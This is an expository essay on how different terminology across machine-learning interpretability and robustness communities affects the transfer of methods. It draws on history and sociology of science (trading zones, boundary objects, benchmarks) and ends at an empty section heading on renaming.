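# Differing vocabularies and the transfer of interpretability and robustness methods between machine learning subfields

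## Research communities, their words, and what it means for a method to transfer

In machine learning, programs learn to do a task from examples. Its subfields often have different words for similar methods, such as "attribution" and "saliency". Both words refer to methods that score how much each part of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph, mattered to a program's answer. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists seven names for the version that works on images, including sensitivity map, pixel attribution map, feature relevance and feature contribution. A student who knows only one of these names could easily miss a paper that uses another.

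Interpretability methods like these help people see why a program gives the answers it does. Robustness methods help keep it reliable when its inputs are strange or somebody has tampered with them. Both matter for the safety of AI systems, and several research communities work on them, each with its own conferences and jargon. The different vocabularies may slow the spread of these methods from the people who have them to the people who need them. If so, an agreed glossary would be one of the easiest safety measures available, but it will change very little if the obstacle is something else.

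### Some basic terms

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as an image into a label, or the start of a sentence into a prediction of the next word. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces good outputs on example data. Most interpretability research concerns neural networks, which are models that compute their output in layers. Each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next.

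An input feature is one item of the input, such as a pixel, a word, or a patient's age. Some features mean much more to people than others. The course notes *Salience Maps* contrast variables like age and heart rate, which a doctor can reason about directly, with pixels, which mean very little on their own.

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one number changes. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises a model's score for "cat" by 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is about 3. Small changes to a pixel with a gradient near zero hardly affect the score. The original kind of saliency map is a picture showing the size of the gradient at every pixel. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that computing gradients takes only one or a few passes through the network, while altering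 the features one at a time takes a fresh run for each.

Anyone can put together a dataset, a task and a scoring rule, but under the definition in *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), they become a benchmark only when a research community adopts them as the common framework for comparing methods.

### The communities

Explainable AI (XAI) began in the 1980s and revived in the late 2010s, when neural networks spread into areas like lending and medicine. It typically tries to explain a single decision about a person, such as a refused loan. Much of its work on neural networks came out of computer vision. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that gradient-based saliency was the dominant interpretability method in vision at the start of the 2020s, although scepticism about it was already growing.

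Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) built an interpretability community of their own. By 2016 they were publishing focused analyses of language models, mostly to find out what the models had learned about linguistic structure. One of their main tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. The community gained a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018 and a track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2020.

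Mechanistic interpretability is younger. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared in public in 2020 in a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers. The aim was to reverse-engineer a network into parts that a person can follow, much as a programmer might recover the source code of a finished program. The work began with vision models and turned to language models in 2021, but the community that formed around it stayed largely separate from the NLP researchers already studying language models. Until mid-2023, its members published mainly on blogs and forums.

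Robustness research covers several problems. Adversarial examples are inputs with tiny changes, invisible to people, that make a model give a wrong answer. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, as when a system trained on daytime footage has to drive at night. Another group of researchers works on detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data, so that a model can flag them instead of giving an unreliable answer. They have several names for this problem, among them anomaly detection, novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection.

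AI safety overlaps with all of these communities because its members share a concern more than a technique. They want to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including catastrophes that more capable systems might cause. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how arguments about such harm drew people into interpretability from outside machine learning, often through the MATS training programme. Not everyone in AI safety thinks interpretability is a good investment.

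The boundaries between these groups are social. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers into communities by the lead authors' background and professional network, because the methods overlap too much to tell the communities apart. Some researchers belong to two communities, and they matter for transfer because they know both vocabularies.

### Synonyms and homonyms

Psychologists named two kinds of confusion over terms about a century ago. The jingle fallacy is the mistake of giving two different things the same name. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter et al., 2024) traces the idea to Edward Thorndike, who described this mistake in 1904. In 1927 Truman Kelley described the reverse, the jangle fallacy, in which one thing has two names and so looks like two things. His example was "intelligence" and "achievement".

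*Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives examples from personality testing. Researchers have used the label "orderliness" both for a measure with the statement "I do unexpected things" and for one with "I can never find anything", though these describe different traits. This is the jingle, or homonym, problem. Researchers have also used the statement "I finish whatever I begin" to measure both "grit" and "conscientiousness", which is the jangle, or synonym, problem.

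*Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) compares the vocabulary of four fields. It lists "feature" in pattern recognition as equivalent to "attribute" in machine learning, "variable" or "regressor" in statistics, and "stimulus dimension" in cognitive psychology. Such synonyms are fairly harmless, since a reader can learn them quickly.

The homonym is harder to spot. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, explain that a feature in traditional machine learning is an attribute of the input data, while in mechanistic interpretability it is a property that the network represents internally. Their example is a curve detector, a part of a vision model that responds to curves and is formally a direction in activation space. An XAI researcher who reads that a team has "found the features" of a model may picture a list of important pixels,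 when the team means something inside the network that no pixel corresponds to. "Mechanistic" is also a homonym. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses, from a strict one that requires a causal claim to a loose one that covers all interpretability research.

Synonyms hide real connections, so people may redo work or miss a warning, while homonyms suggest connections that don't exist. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) borrows Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for terms that carry many meanings, and gives "interpretability" as an example because papers that seem to be discussing the same thing may be about different concepts.

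*Beyond redundancy* argues that recent worry in psychology has centred on duplicate names, partly because standard statistical tools can detect redundancy, and that researchers then too easily mistake real differences for duplication. Anyone measuring how vocabularies differ across machine learning could make the same mistake. Wulff and Mata similarly note that a theory may need to separate a person's feeling of stress from the body's cortisol response, even though the two are close in meaning. To tell whether two terms are synonyms, researchers have to check in each case what people do under each name.

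### From hearing of a method to using it

A method, result or warning transfers when one community uses what another developed. Citation is weaker evidence of transfer than use is, because an author can cite a paper in passing and ignore its advice, or use a technique for years without knowing who had it first. Before using the work, somebody in the receiving community has to hear of it, recognize it as relevant, trust it and be able to run it. Names can matter most in the first two steps.

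Researchers learn of results from colleagues, conferences and social media, but also from keyword searches, which depend on the words papers use. In one query for their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) searched databases for "attribution" OR "saliency", presumably because either word alone would have missed part of the literature. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had more trouble when they searched for mechanistic interpretability. Their search missed relevant papers that did not use the label and returned unrelated ones from biology, physics and engineering, where mechanistic explanation is an old idea. It also missed some work that was on blogs, which the databases do not index.

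Different names can make it harder to recognize a method as relevant. For example, two families of methods work by removing something and seeing what changes. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers who remove parts of an input also call their methods "removal-based", while those who remove training examples call theirs "retraining-based". A reader who knows one family would find little in the other's name to suggest that they are related. But a formula or a few lines of code can reveal the connection, and people do recognize related methods without an agreed glossary. Saphra and Wiegreffe, for instance, list NLP researchers who had borrowed saliency methods from computer vision by 2016.

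When researchers decide whether to trust a method from another subfield, clear definitions matter more than shared labels. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of adversarial examples, where a large community formed quickly to find defences. It had no clear definition of what counted as adversarial, and each team could choose its own threat model, meaning its assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. Other researchers soon showed that many of the defences did not work. Although everyone used the same word, an outsider reading those early papers had no good way to tell which claims to believe. Methods can also be hard to trust for reasons that better definitions would not fix. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below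 0.5 (1 would be perfect agreement).

Being able to run a method is mostly a matter of code, computing power and access to the model. Influence functions, for example, estimate how a model would change if one training example were missing. Statisticians had them for linear regression by 1980, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in 2017. The method needs the inverse of a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights, which means a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Researchers first needed workable approximations, and using the same name in both fields would not have supplied them.

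A method can be known, trusted and ready to run, and still not answer the question that its new users have. Differences in vocabulary matter here when those users are outside computer science. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) compares what "transparent" means to European lawmakers and to developers. Lawmakers mean that people get meaningful information about a system's logic, while developers usually mean that someone can follow its mechanics and take it apart. An engineer could therefore deliver a system that is transparent in the developers' sense but of no use to a regulator.

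### Glossaries that disagree

XAI researchers have repeatedly tried to agree on their terms. Surveys in the field commonly open with complaints about terminology. Graziani and colleagues list six papers that treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as equivalent and eight that separate them, and their text places a 2018 paper by Zachary Lipton on both sides. They held a round table with 18 experts from the technical and social sciences and proposed a terminology that all of them could use.

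The proposals differ, however. Palacio and colleagues define interpretation as assigning meaning to an explanation, so a person interprets a saliency map by saying what its colours stand for. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use interpretability for a system's internal workings and explainability for its outputs. Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. By that definition, a saliency map does not make a network more interpretable, because it leaves the structure unchanged.

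The taxonomies that sort methods into families have the same problem. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found that they sort methods by how they work, by what they produce, by several independent properties, or by a mixture of these. Some of this variation is reasonable because the taxonomies serve different readers, but some is harder to justify. For example, two taxonomies disagree about Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, both widely used attribution methods. One calls DeepLIFT perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients gradient-based. The other puts Integrated Gradients with the perturbation methods and DeepLIFT with the methods that exploit the network's structure, which is the group where gradient methods belong. Speith proposes several remedies, including another taxonomy.

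Methods can still transfer despite this confusion. Speith could compare how five taxonomies classify LIME, a popular method that approximates a model with a simpler one, only because all five call it LIME. Names of individual methods seem much more stable than names of families of methods, and a researcher looking for a particular method does not need a settled definition of "interpretability". The confusion probably hinders researchers more when they have a problem but do not yet know which method to look for.

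Researchers hold roughly three views of these differences. The first is that separate vocabularies have slowed transfer. Zhang and colleagues lean this way when they describe communities studying similar techniques in isolation. The second is that separate vocabularies are useful because they reflect real differences in aims and theory. Wulff and Mata take this possibility seriously for psychology, even as they call for fewer redundant terms. The third is that differences in vocabulary result from other barriers, as Saphra and Wiegreffe argue when they trace the many meanings of "mechanistic" to a cultural divide between the people who use it.

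## How science studies explains shared languages between fields

Historians and sociologists of science have long studied how groups that use words differently manage to work together. Their theories, drawn from cases in physics, zoology and medicine, have different implications for when a method should pass from one machine learning subfield to another.

### Kuhn's problem and Galison's answer

Thomas Kuhn, the historian who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), claimed that scientists with different fundamental theories partly fail to understand each other. His standard example was mass, which is the same at any speed in Newton's physics but grows with speed in Einstein's, as physicists then described it. Kuhn held that the two can be compared only at low speeds, and that even there they are different concepts. He called such theories incommensurable, meaning that there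 is no neutral language into which both can be translated without loss.

The historian Peter Galison disagreed, pointing to what physicists did in their laboratories. In *Trading Zone*, he describes four theorists of the early 1900s, Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein, who had incompatible ideas about the electron. Abraham and Lorentz thought its mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field, while Einstein made no such assumption. Experimenters sent fast electrons through electric and magnetic fields and worked out the mass from how far the beams bent. All four theorists accepted that these measurements bore on their theories, even though they did not agree on what mass was. Lorentz thought the first data had refuted him. Einstein doubted that the experimenter had done the work properly, but never doubted that it was relevant.

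This left Galison with a larger problem, and he recalls in *Trading with the Enemy* (2010) that he was stuck on it for years. Kuhn had identified scientific communities by their shared beliefs about what exists and how to study it, and by their separate journals and meetings. By those criteria, the theorists, experimenters and instrument makers of a single decade were already separate communities. Incommensurability would then divide colleagues in the same building as well as scientists on either side of a revolution. The interpretability communities would also meet Kuhn's criteria, since they have separate venues and different ideas of what counts as an explanation.

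Galison drew on anthropology to explain how scientists from different fields can work together. Two peoples need only agree on the exchange to trade a salt shaker for a statuette, even if one regards the statuette as sacred and the other as an ornament. Galison called the setting where scientists make similar exchanges a trading zone.

If Kuhn is right, methods should transfer poorly between subfields that disagree about what counts as an explanation. Familiar words should cause the most trouble, because each side interprets them through its own theory. The two meanings of "feature" fit this prediction well. A glossary would help with such words, but it could not settle the underlying disagreement.

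### Radar, and how a pidgin grows

Galison's most detailed case is the Radiation Laboratory, which opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 1940 to develop microwave radar. Its first room had a corner for each part of a radar set. In the corner for the display, an engineer who had recorded sound for a film studio worked beside a physicist from Yale. Techniques spread faster when people worked in the same group than through seminars or written reports. One physicist at the laboratory complained that the seminars were too shallow to pass on techniques and that the reports were too detailed or went unread.

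The theorist Julian Schwinger had to help engineers calculate how microwaves would behave in a network of metal pipes. Ordinary circuit theory failed because microwave wavelengths are about as long as the components, so energy radiates away from a wire or resistor. Schwinger could start from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but solving them again for every junction and cavity was impractical for engineers building radar sets.

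The engineers replaced awkward devices such as loudspeakers, on paper, with an "equivalent circuit" of simple electrical parts that gave the same output for the same input. Schwinger came to do the same for microwave hardware. He worked out the fields around a junction, kept only what affected the signal far away, and used that to set the values of a simple circuit. An engineer could then do the remaining calculations with ordinary algebra.

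Galison insists that the physicists and radio engineers built a small jargon together rather than translating between their languages. The quantities Schwinger calculated were new to physicists, and the hardware was new to radio engineers, so neither side had an existing word to match with one of the other's. Schwinger also brought the engineers' way of thinking back to physics. After the war he worked on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact, where calculations kept giving infinite answers. He separated what experiments could measure from the details of very high-energy processes, and absorbed those details into a few parameters. He credited the radar work with leading him to this method, called renormalization.

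In this case a method passed between two very different fields, although most radio engineers never learned quantum field theory. Galison suspects that the engineers supplied ways of calculating while the physicists, who had more prestige, supplied the terms. If borrowing often works like this, anyone who tracks it by vocabulary alone will credit the wrong group.

Galison took his account of such jargons from linguists who study contact between peoples. In *Material Culture, Theoretical Culture, and Delocalization* (2005), he separates three stages. A trading jargon is a few isolated terms. A pidgin has enough structure for more complex exchanges, but nobody speaks it as a first language. A creole is rich enough for people to grow up speaking it. In what is now Papua New Guinea, the Motu people used a simplified form of their language to trade pots for game. Colonial police, many of them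 not native speakers, adopted it and expanded it for their work. The people they arrested, often of high standing, carried "Police Motu" home, which raised its status. Eventually it was used for radio programmes.

Microwave electronics developed in the same way. The laboratory's seminars became courses, and after the war students could train in the subject without a background in either field theory or radio engineering. Biochemistry is a larger example. But many pidgins die out. Some Korean-English pidgins of the Korean War vanished when the fighting stopped. Nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to turn "neutronics" into a field after 1945, but it more or less disappeared too.

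Specialists also write simplified versions on purpose. In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook on quantum field theory. The first volume was for experimenters and gave rules for drawing diagrams and calculating from them. They left the general proofs for the second. The closest equivalent in machine learning is a tutorial, or a software function that produces a saliency map in one line of code.

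On Galison's account, a method should move between two subfields when they have a specific job to do together and someone has reduced it to rules that outsiders can follow. The subfields need at most a few shared terms. But someone who reads only the first volume learns how to calculate without seeing the proofs that justify the rules. Similarly, a machine learning researcher who picks up a method from a tutorial could miss the known reasons to distrust it.

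### A museum that ran without agreement

Trading zones depend on people talking to each other. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, describe cooperation that needed much less talk. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist with a sugar and shipping fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley in 1908. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, wanted to show how changing environments drive evolution. He needed records of where animals lived over many decades, and far more specimens than he could collect himself.

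The people he depended on wanted other things. Amateur collectors enjoyed camping and hoped to conserve California's wildlife, and the university wanted prestige. Trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained that it was nearly impossible to stop them from hitting animals on the head and breaking the skulls.

Grinnell standardized collecting by having collectors preserve each animal in a set way and note its habitat and time of capture in a standard format. They could do this without knowing any evolutionary biology, and the records were good enough for Grinnell to map species against temperature or rainfall.

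Star and Griesemer call the things these groups shared boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognize it as the same thing. In common use it is loosely defined, and each group defines it more tightly for its own work. The authors list four types:

- *Repositories* are indexed collections, like the museum itself, from which each group takes what it needs.
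- *Ideal types* are descriptions vague enough to fit many cases, like the concept of a species.
- *Coincident boundaries* are shared outlines with different contents. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones within the same state border.
- *Standardized forms* are like the ones that collectors filled in.

The account rests mainly on the records of Grinnell and Alexander, and Star and Griesemer admit that the managers' view is much fuller than the trappers'. The term "boundary object" has also spread widely. In *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star criticizes later users for concentrating on flexible meaning and paying too little attention to the working arrangements around the object. Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, questions whether everything that moves between communities should be called a boundary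 object.

In machine learning, a public dataset or a released model can serve as a boundary object. For example, NLP researchers have probed GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, for knowledge of grammar, while mechanistic interpretability researchers have searched it for circuits, small groups of components that together carry out a task. Star and Griesemer's theory implies that results should transfer most easily between subfields that study the same objects, since each can check the other's findings on its own copy. The subfields' interpretations of those findings could still differ as much as Grinnell's and the trappers' did.

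### Why cancer researchers changed methods so quickly

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Fujimura asks why many research groups changed their methods within a few years, which borrowing a specimen or a dataset does not require. Before the mid-1970s, immunologists, geneticists, biochemists and others each studied cancer in their own way, and molecular biologists played little part. By 1984 researchers from many of these specialties were studying oncogenes, cancer genes that arise when certain normal genes in a cell change. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, the year it created the category, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987.

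Fujimura's explanation is that cancer researchers in different specialties adopted a standardized package, a theory bundled with standard tools for testing it. Proponents claimed that the theory covered cancers caused by viruses, chemicals, radiation and inheritance, so researchers in almost every specialty could find a question in it. The tools were techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA. Laboratories could buy the materials by mail, follow manuals known as cookbooks, and order ready-made probes for particular genes. (These probes are pieces of DNA, unrelated to the classifiers that NLP researchers call probes.) Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for DNA sequencing, described a student with no sequencing experience whose thesis project was to sequence a small DNA molecule. The student worked out about 1,000 letters in seven months and the rest in the next six.

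The tools made experiments possible, and newcomers used the theory to decide which experiments were worth doing. Together, the tools and theory gave researchers what Fujimura calls doable problems, which a laboratory could finish with its own staff and money in time for the next grant application. Once enough researchers, funders and companies had committed, others joined because so many already had.

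The name "oncogene" helped to raise money. The director of the National Cancer Institute told Fujimura that members of Congress would fall asleep if he tried to explain molecular genetics, but that they knew the word "oncogenes" and paid attention when he said they had genes inside them that were thought to cause cancer. The name would have done little for a laboratory without the manuals and materials.

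Fujimura studied one success and leaves it to further research to determine whether packages matter as much elsewhere. One senior scientist also saw a downside, complaining that short deadlines pushed young researchers towards easy additions to popular work and away from hard, basic problems.

Fujimura's work suggests that a machine learning method should spread fastest when it comes with both easy-to-use tools and an explanation of what its results mean. Software for training probes would provide only the tools if it left newcomers unsure how to interpret a probe's accuracy.

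### People who can speak both languages

Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman argue that "trading zone" has become a label for almost any collaboration. They divide trading zones into four types, based on whether the groups cooperate freely or one coerces the other, and whether they end up with one culture or keep several.

| | The groups merge into one culture | The groups stay distinct |
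|---|---|---|
| **They cooperate** | *Inter-language*: they build a new shared language, as in biochemistry | *Fractionated*: they share objects, or rely on people who know both languages |
| **One coerces the other** | *Subversive*: one group's language and practices replace the other's | *Enforced*: one group makes the other work without sharing its understanding, as with galley slaves |

"Trading Zones and Interactional Expertise" (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2007) classifies exchanges between fields by whether they are collaborative or coerced, and by whether the fields' cultures merge or stay distinct. The growth of a pidgin into a creole belongs only in the category where exchange is collaborative and cultures merge. Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology is an example of a "fractionated" trading zone, where groups collaborate but their cultures stay distinct. Coercion can also occur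 in machine learning, as when a researcher adopts another field's terms because reviewers will otherwise reject the paper.

People who know both languages have what Collins calls interactional expertise. A review in American Scientist describes it as the ability to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk". Collins is the standard example. After years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, he could discuss their work fluently but could not do the experiments or the mathematics. In one test, nine experts compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a gravitational-wave physicist. Seven could not tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) says that scientists have this expertise too, not only the sociologists who study them.

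Two machine learning subfields could therefore keep separate vocabularies indefinitely and still exchange methods, provided that enough people can hold a serious conversation in both. Methods should move between the subfields as these people do, through joint students, reviewers and authors who publish in both. Transfer should stall where there are no such people, even if there is a good glossary.

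### Two literatures with the same words

All of these theories start with groups that already have some contact. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, studied what happens when there is none. His 1986 paper *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* drew on two sets of medical papers that did not cite each other. One set covered Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. It reported that patients tended to have thicker blood, platelets that clumped more easily, and vessels that tightened too much. The other set reported that fish oil thinned the blood, reduced clumping and relaxed the vessels. Apparently nobody had put these findings together before Swanson, who proposed fish oil as a treatment.

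A small controlled trial in 1989 partly supported him. Fish oil improved cold tolerance in patients with Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

Swanson's case shows that shared words are not enough to move knowledge between fields. The terms "blood viscosity" and "platelet aggregation" appeared in both literatures, which made the connection possible to find. The literatures stayed separate because researchers on one subject had no reason to read about the other. The case therefore does not support very well the warning about specialist jargon that people often draw from it.

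Different vocabularies can still hide connections of the kind Swanson found. He and Neil Smalheiser later built software that looked for connections by finding words common to the titles in two literatures. Such a search can miss a link when each literature has its own name for the concept that connects them. Swanson's case also differs from the transfer of an existing method, because it concerned a new hypothesis that nobody in either field had stated. A saliency method that already works in computer vision is much easier to notice, because its users advertise it.

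Nobody can check every pair of literatures, since a thousand specialties make 499,500 pairs, and most would yield nothing. If machine learning is like medicine in this respect, researchers in subfields that do not cite each other will probably leave each other's warnings and results unused, even where their terms match, until somebody has a reason to read both literatures.

### Machine learning's own device

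Machine learning researchers who don't know each other have a way of coordinating their work that relies little on shared theory and grew out of a funding crisis. In 1966 a committee chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs reported to the US government that machine translation was disappointing, and funding collapsed. Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition, arguing that its researchers could impress sponsors without showing real progress. When DARPA, the US military's research agency, returned to speech in the mid-1980s, its programme manager Charles Wayne needed results that sceptics could not dismiss.

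Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes three main parts of the common task method. Researchers and sponsors first agreed on a detailed evaluation plan and published it. A government standards institute wrote the scoring software and released it at the start. Everyone received the same training data, while the organizers held back the final test data. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho reduces the method to a public training dataset, a set of competitors with the same prediction task, and a referee who automatically scores their entries on hidden data. Donoho thinks the method explains much of machine learning's success.

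The two descriptions put the agreement in slightly different places. Liberman's evaluation plan is where people argue about words. A standard score in speech recognition, for instance, is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

If the correct transcript has 100 words and a system gets four wrong, leaves out three and adds one, its error rate is 8%. The competitors must agree on what counts as a word, including how to treat "gonna" or a half-finished syllable, but not on what a speech sound is or how people understand speech. Donoho starts from a task in which somebody has already settled what counts as a word.

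Shared scoring spread to machine translation, where DARPA funded similar evaluations from the early 1990s. By then, IBM researchers had already applied statistical techniques from speech recognition to translation between French and English. The same group worked in both subfields, so shared scoring cannot fully explain this transfer, and the scores mattered more for persuading researchers outside the group.

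ImageNet is the best-known later case. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced this collection of labelled photographs in 2009. They took its categories from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms, and paid online workers to check the images. An annual contest based on ImageNet began in 2010, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Programs made five guesses per image, and an image counted as an error only if all five were wrong. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

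Researchers had used neural networks to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s, but many vision researchers still preferred hand-designed features. Within a few years of the 2012 result, nearly all the leading entries were neural networks. Researchers who had favored other methods could switch without first accepting a theory of learning or adopting new terms, because both sides already accepted the score. But the winners also had far more data than earlier researchers, and graphics chips fast enough to use it. They also released their code, which made the method something like one of Fujimura's packages.

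Galison describes a similar case from around 1990, when some mathematicians and string theorists who found each other's methods incomprehensible each counted the same kind of curve on the same geometric space. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians got 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and their corrected answer matched the physicists'. Because both groups could check the number, each had a reason to learn how the other had got it. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

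Competitors in a common task have less reason to develop a shared language, since they can copy the winning method and ignore the ideas behind it. Critics also say that benchmarks make research too uniform. Still, the history suggests that methods should move fastest between subfields that accept the same score. Robustness methods would then transfer faster than interpretability methods, because researchers can count a model's errors on altered images but often have no correct explanation to score against.

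### Where the predictions conflict

These accounts disagree most over whether subfields need a full common vocabulary. Kuhn's account implies that some meaning will always be lost without one, and that very different theories cannot have a complete one. In Galison's account, subfields need only a few shared terms for the job at hand. Grinnell's collectors needed a shared form, and speech researchers needed a shared rule for counting errors. Collins and his colleagues would leave both vocabularies as they are and look for people who speak both. Apart from Kuhn, these writers give little reason to expect much from a glossary of the whole field, though several would expect a lot from precise definitions of a few things that people use together.

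These accounts also differ on what moves between fields along with a method. Fujimura's package includes a theory as well as tools, so people who adopt it should learn what the results mean. Boundary objects and benchmarks let each group keep its own interpretation. If an attribution method reached a new subfield through a shared dataset or a line of code, its new users might never learn of failures its first users knew about. Papers that cite the method but not its critics would be a sign of this.

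These cases also differ in how much personal contact they involved. The radar physicists learned by working in the same room, and Collins spent years among the people he studied. Swanson made his connection by reading, and ImageNet's competitors could submit entries from anywhere. If personal contact matters most, methods should follow people who change fields or collaborate across them. If shared tasks matter most, methods should spread soon after a common benchmark appears, even among researchers who have never worked together.

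All of these theories rest mainly on successes. Galison studies radar in detail but mentions neutronics and a few other failures only in passing. Many failed collaborations may also have had a shared object or a simplified language, in which case neither would reliably predict when transfer happens. Machine learning is a good place to compare successes with failures, because some of its methods spread quickly and others spread late or barely at all.

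If Galison is right about creoles, successful exchange can produce new jargon. Biochemists have terms that neither a biologist nor a chemist would know without training. A growing number of vocabularies in machine learning could therefore mean either that its subfields are drifting apart or that some have worked together long enough to form a new subfield.

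## The case that separate vocabularies have slowed transfer

People who think separate vocabularies slow transfer argue that newcomers learn one community's terms and find papers by searching for them. If another community has already solved part of the problem under a different name, newcomers won't find or cite the solution and may repeat a mistake that others corrected years ago. Their main example is language models, which two interpretability communities have studied in parallel.

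### Two communities, one kind of model

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the split between NLP interpretability and mechanistic interpretability a historical accident. When Chris Olah's term "mechanistic interpretability" appeared in 2020, machine learning researchers treated image classification as the core of their field and language as an application. At that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference. Olah has confirmed that he chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, then the usual approach to interpretability in vision.

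That contrast was useful in vision but not in language. NLP researchers were already looking inside networks by training probes, studying single neurons and mapping attention, the part of a language model that controls how much each word draws on the others. When the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, their label distinguished their work from saliency methods, which NLP researchers used little, but did not indicate how circuit analysis differed from probing or neuron analysis. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider circuit analysis a direct continuation of the earlier NLP work.

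The two groups had little contact. Mechanistic researchers posted on forums that many NLP researchers did not know about, and may have mistaken the NLP researchers' silence there for lack of interest. Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could finish one without learning that the earlier work existed.

The groups came into contact in 2023, when mechanistic papers began to appear at academic conferences and NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, welcomed a paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations but objected that it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines (existing methods a new one has to beat). Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing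 again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in one post had already appeared in print, and that such omissions were "not atypical".

Researchers whose papers go uncited have an obvious interest in saying so, and a social media post is weak evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe make the more substantial point that mechanistic researchers also repeated two debates NLP researchers had already had. One was about whether a correlation between a neuron and a concept shows anything about how the model works, and the other was about whether to study single units or larger subnetworks.

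### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The label itself became a source of confusion. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in use:

- *Narrow technical:* research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, at some stage between its input and its output.
- *Broad technical:* any research that describes a network's internals.
- *Narrow cultural:* any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
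- *Broad cultural:* any research on interpretability, especially of language models.

Induction heads, components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern, illustrate the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic". Given "ABABA", they find the "B" that followed an earlier "A" and raise the model's score for "B". This account is mechanistic because it describes what the parts do and how they change the output. A test that only compares inputs with outputs would not count, and neither would a probe that finds a correlation. Some researchers want a stricter definition, under which an explanation must trace the whole causal path from input to output. The account of induction heads would not meet that definition, because it leaves out how the model recognizes that "ABABA" repeats.

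The narrow cultural meaning of "mechanistic" depends on who did the work, which leads to odd classifications. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic. In this technique, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. Nanda credited it to a paper on editing facts stored in a model, yet classed that paper as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique further back, to two papers from 2020. The original contrast with gradient-based attribution has also faded, since mechanistic researchers now use it themselves.

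When a label depends on who wrote a paper, searching for it finds one group's work with a method and misses another group's work with the same method. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had this problem in their own search, and they suspect that many people doing relevant research do not know that others would call their work mechanistic.

Since 2023 many NLP researchers have adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability", partly because students and funders like it. Sharing the label should have helped a great deal if vocabulary were the main obstacle, but Saphra and Wiegreffe think it hides a division that still leads to duplicated research. They note that researchers usually settle disagreements over terms by arguing in the same venues, which had not happened here. Their history is therefore stronger evidence that transfer was slow than that differing vocabularies slowed it.

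### Casper's charge of renaming

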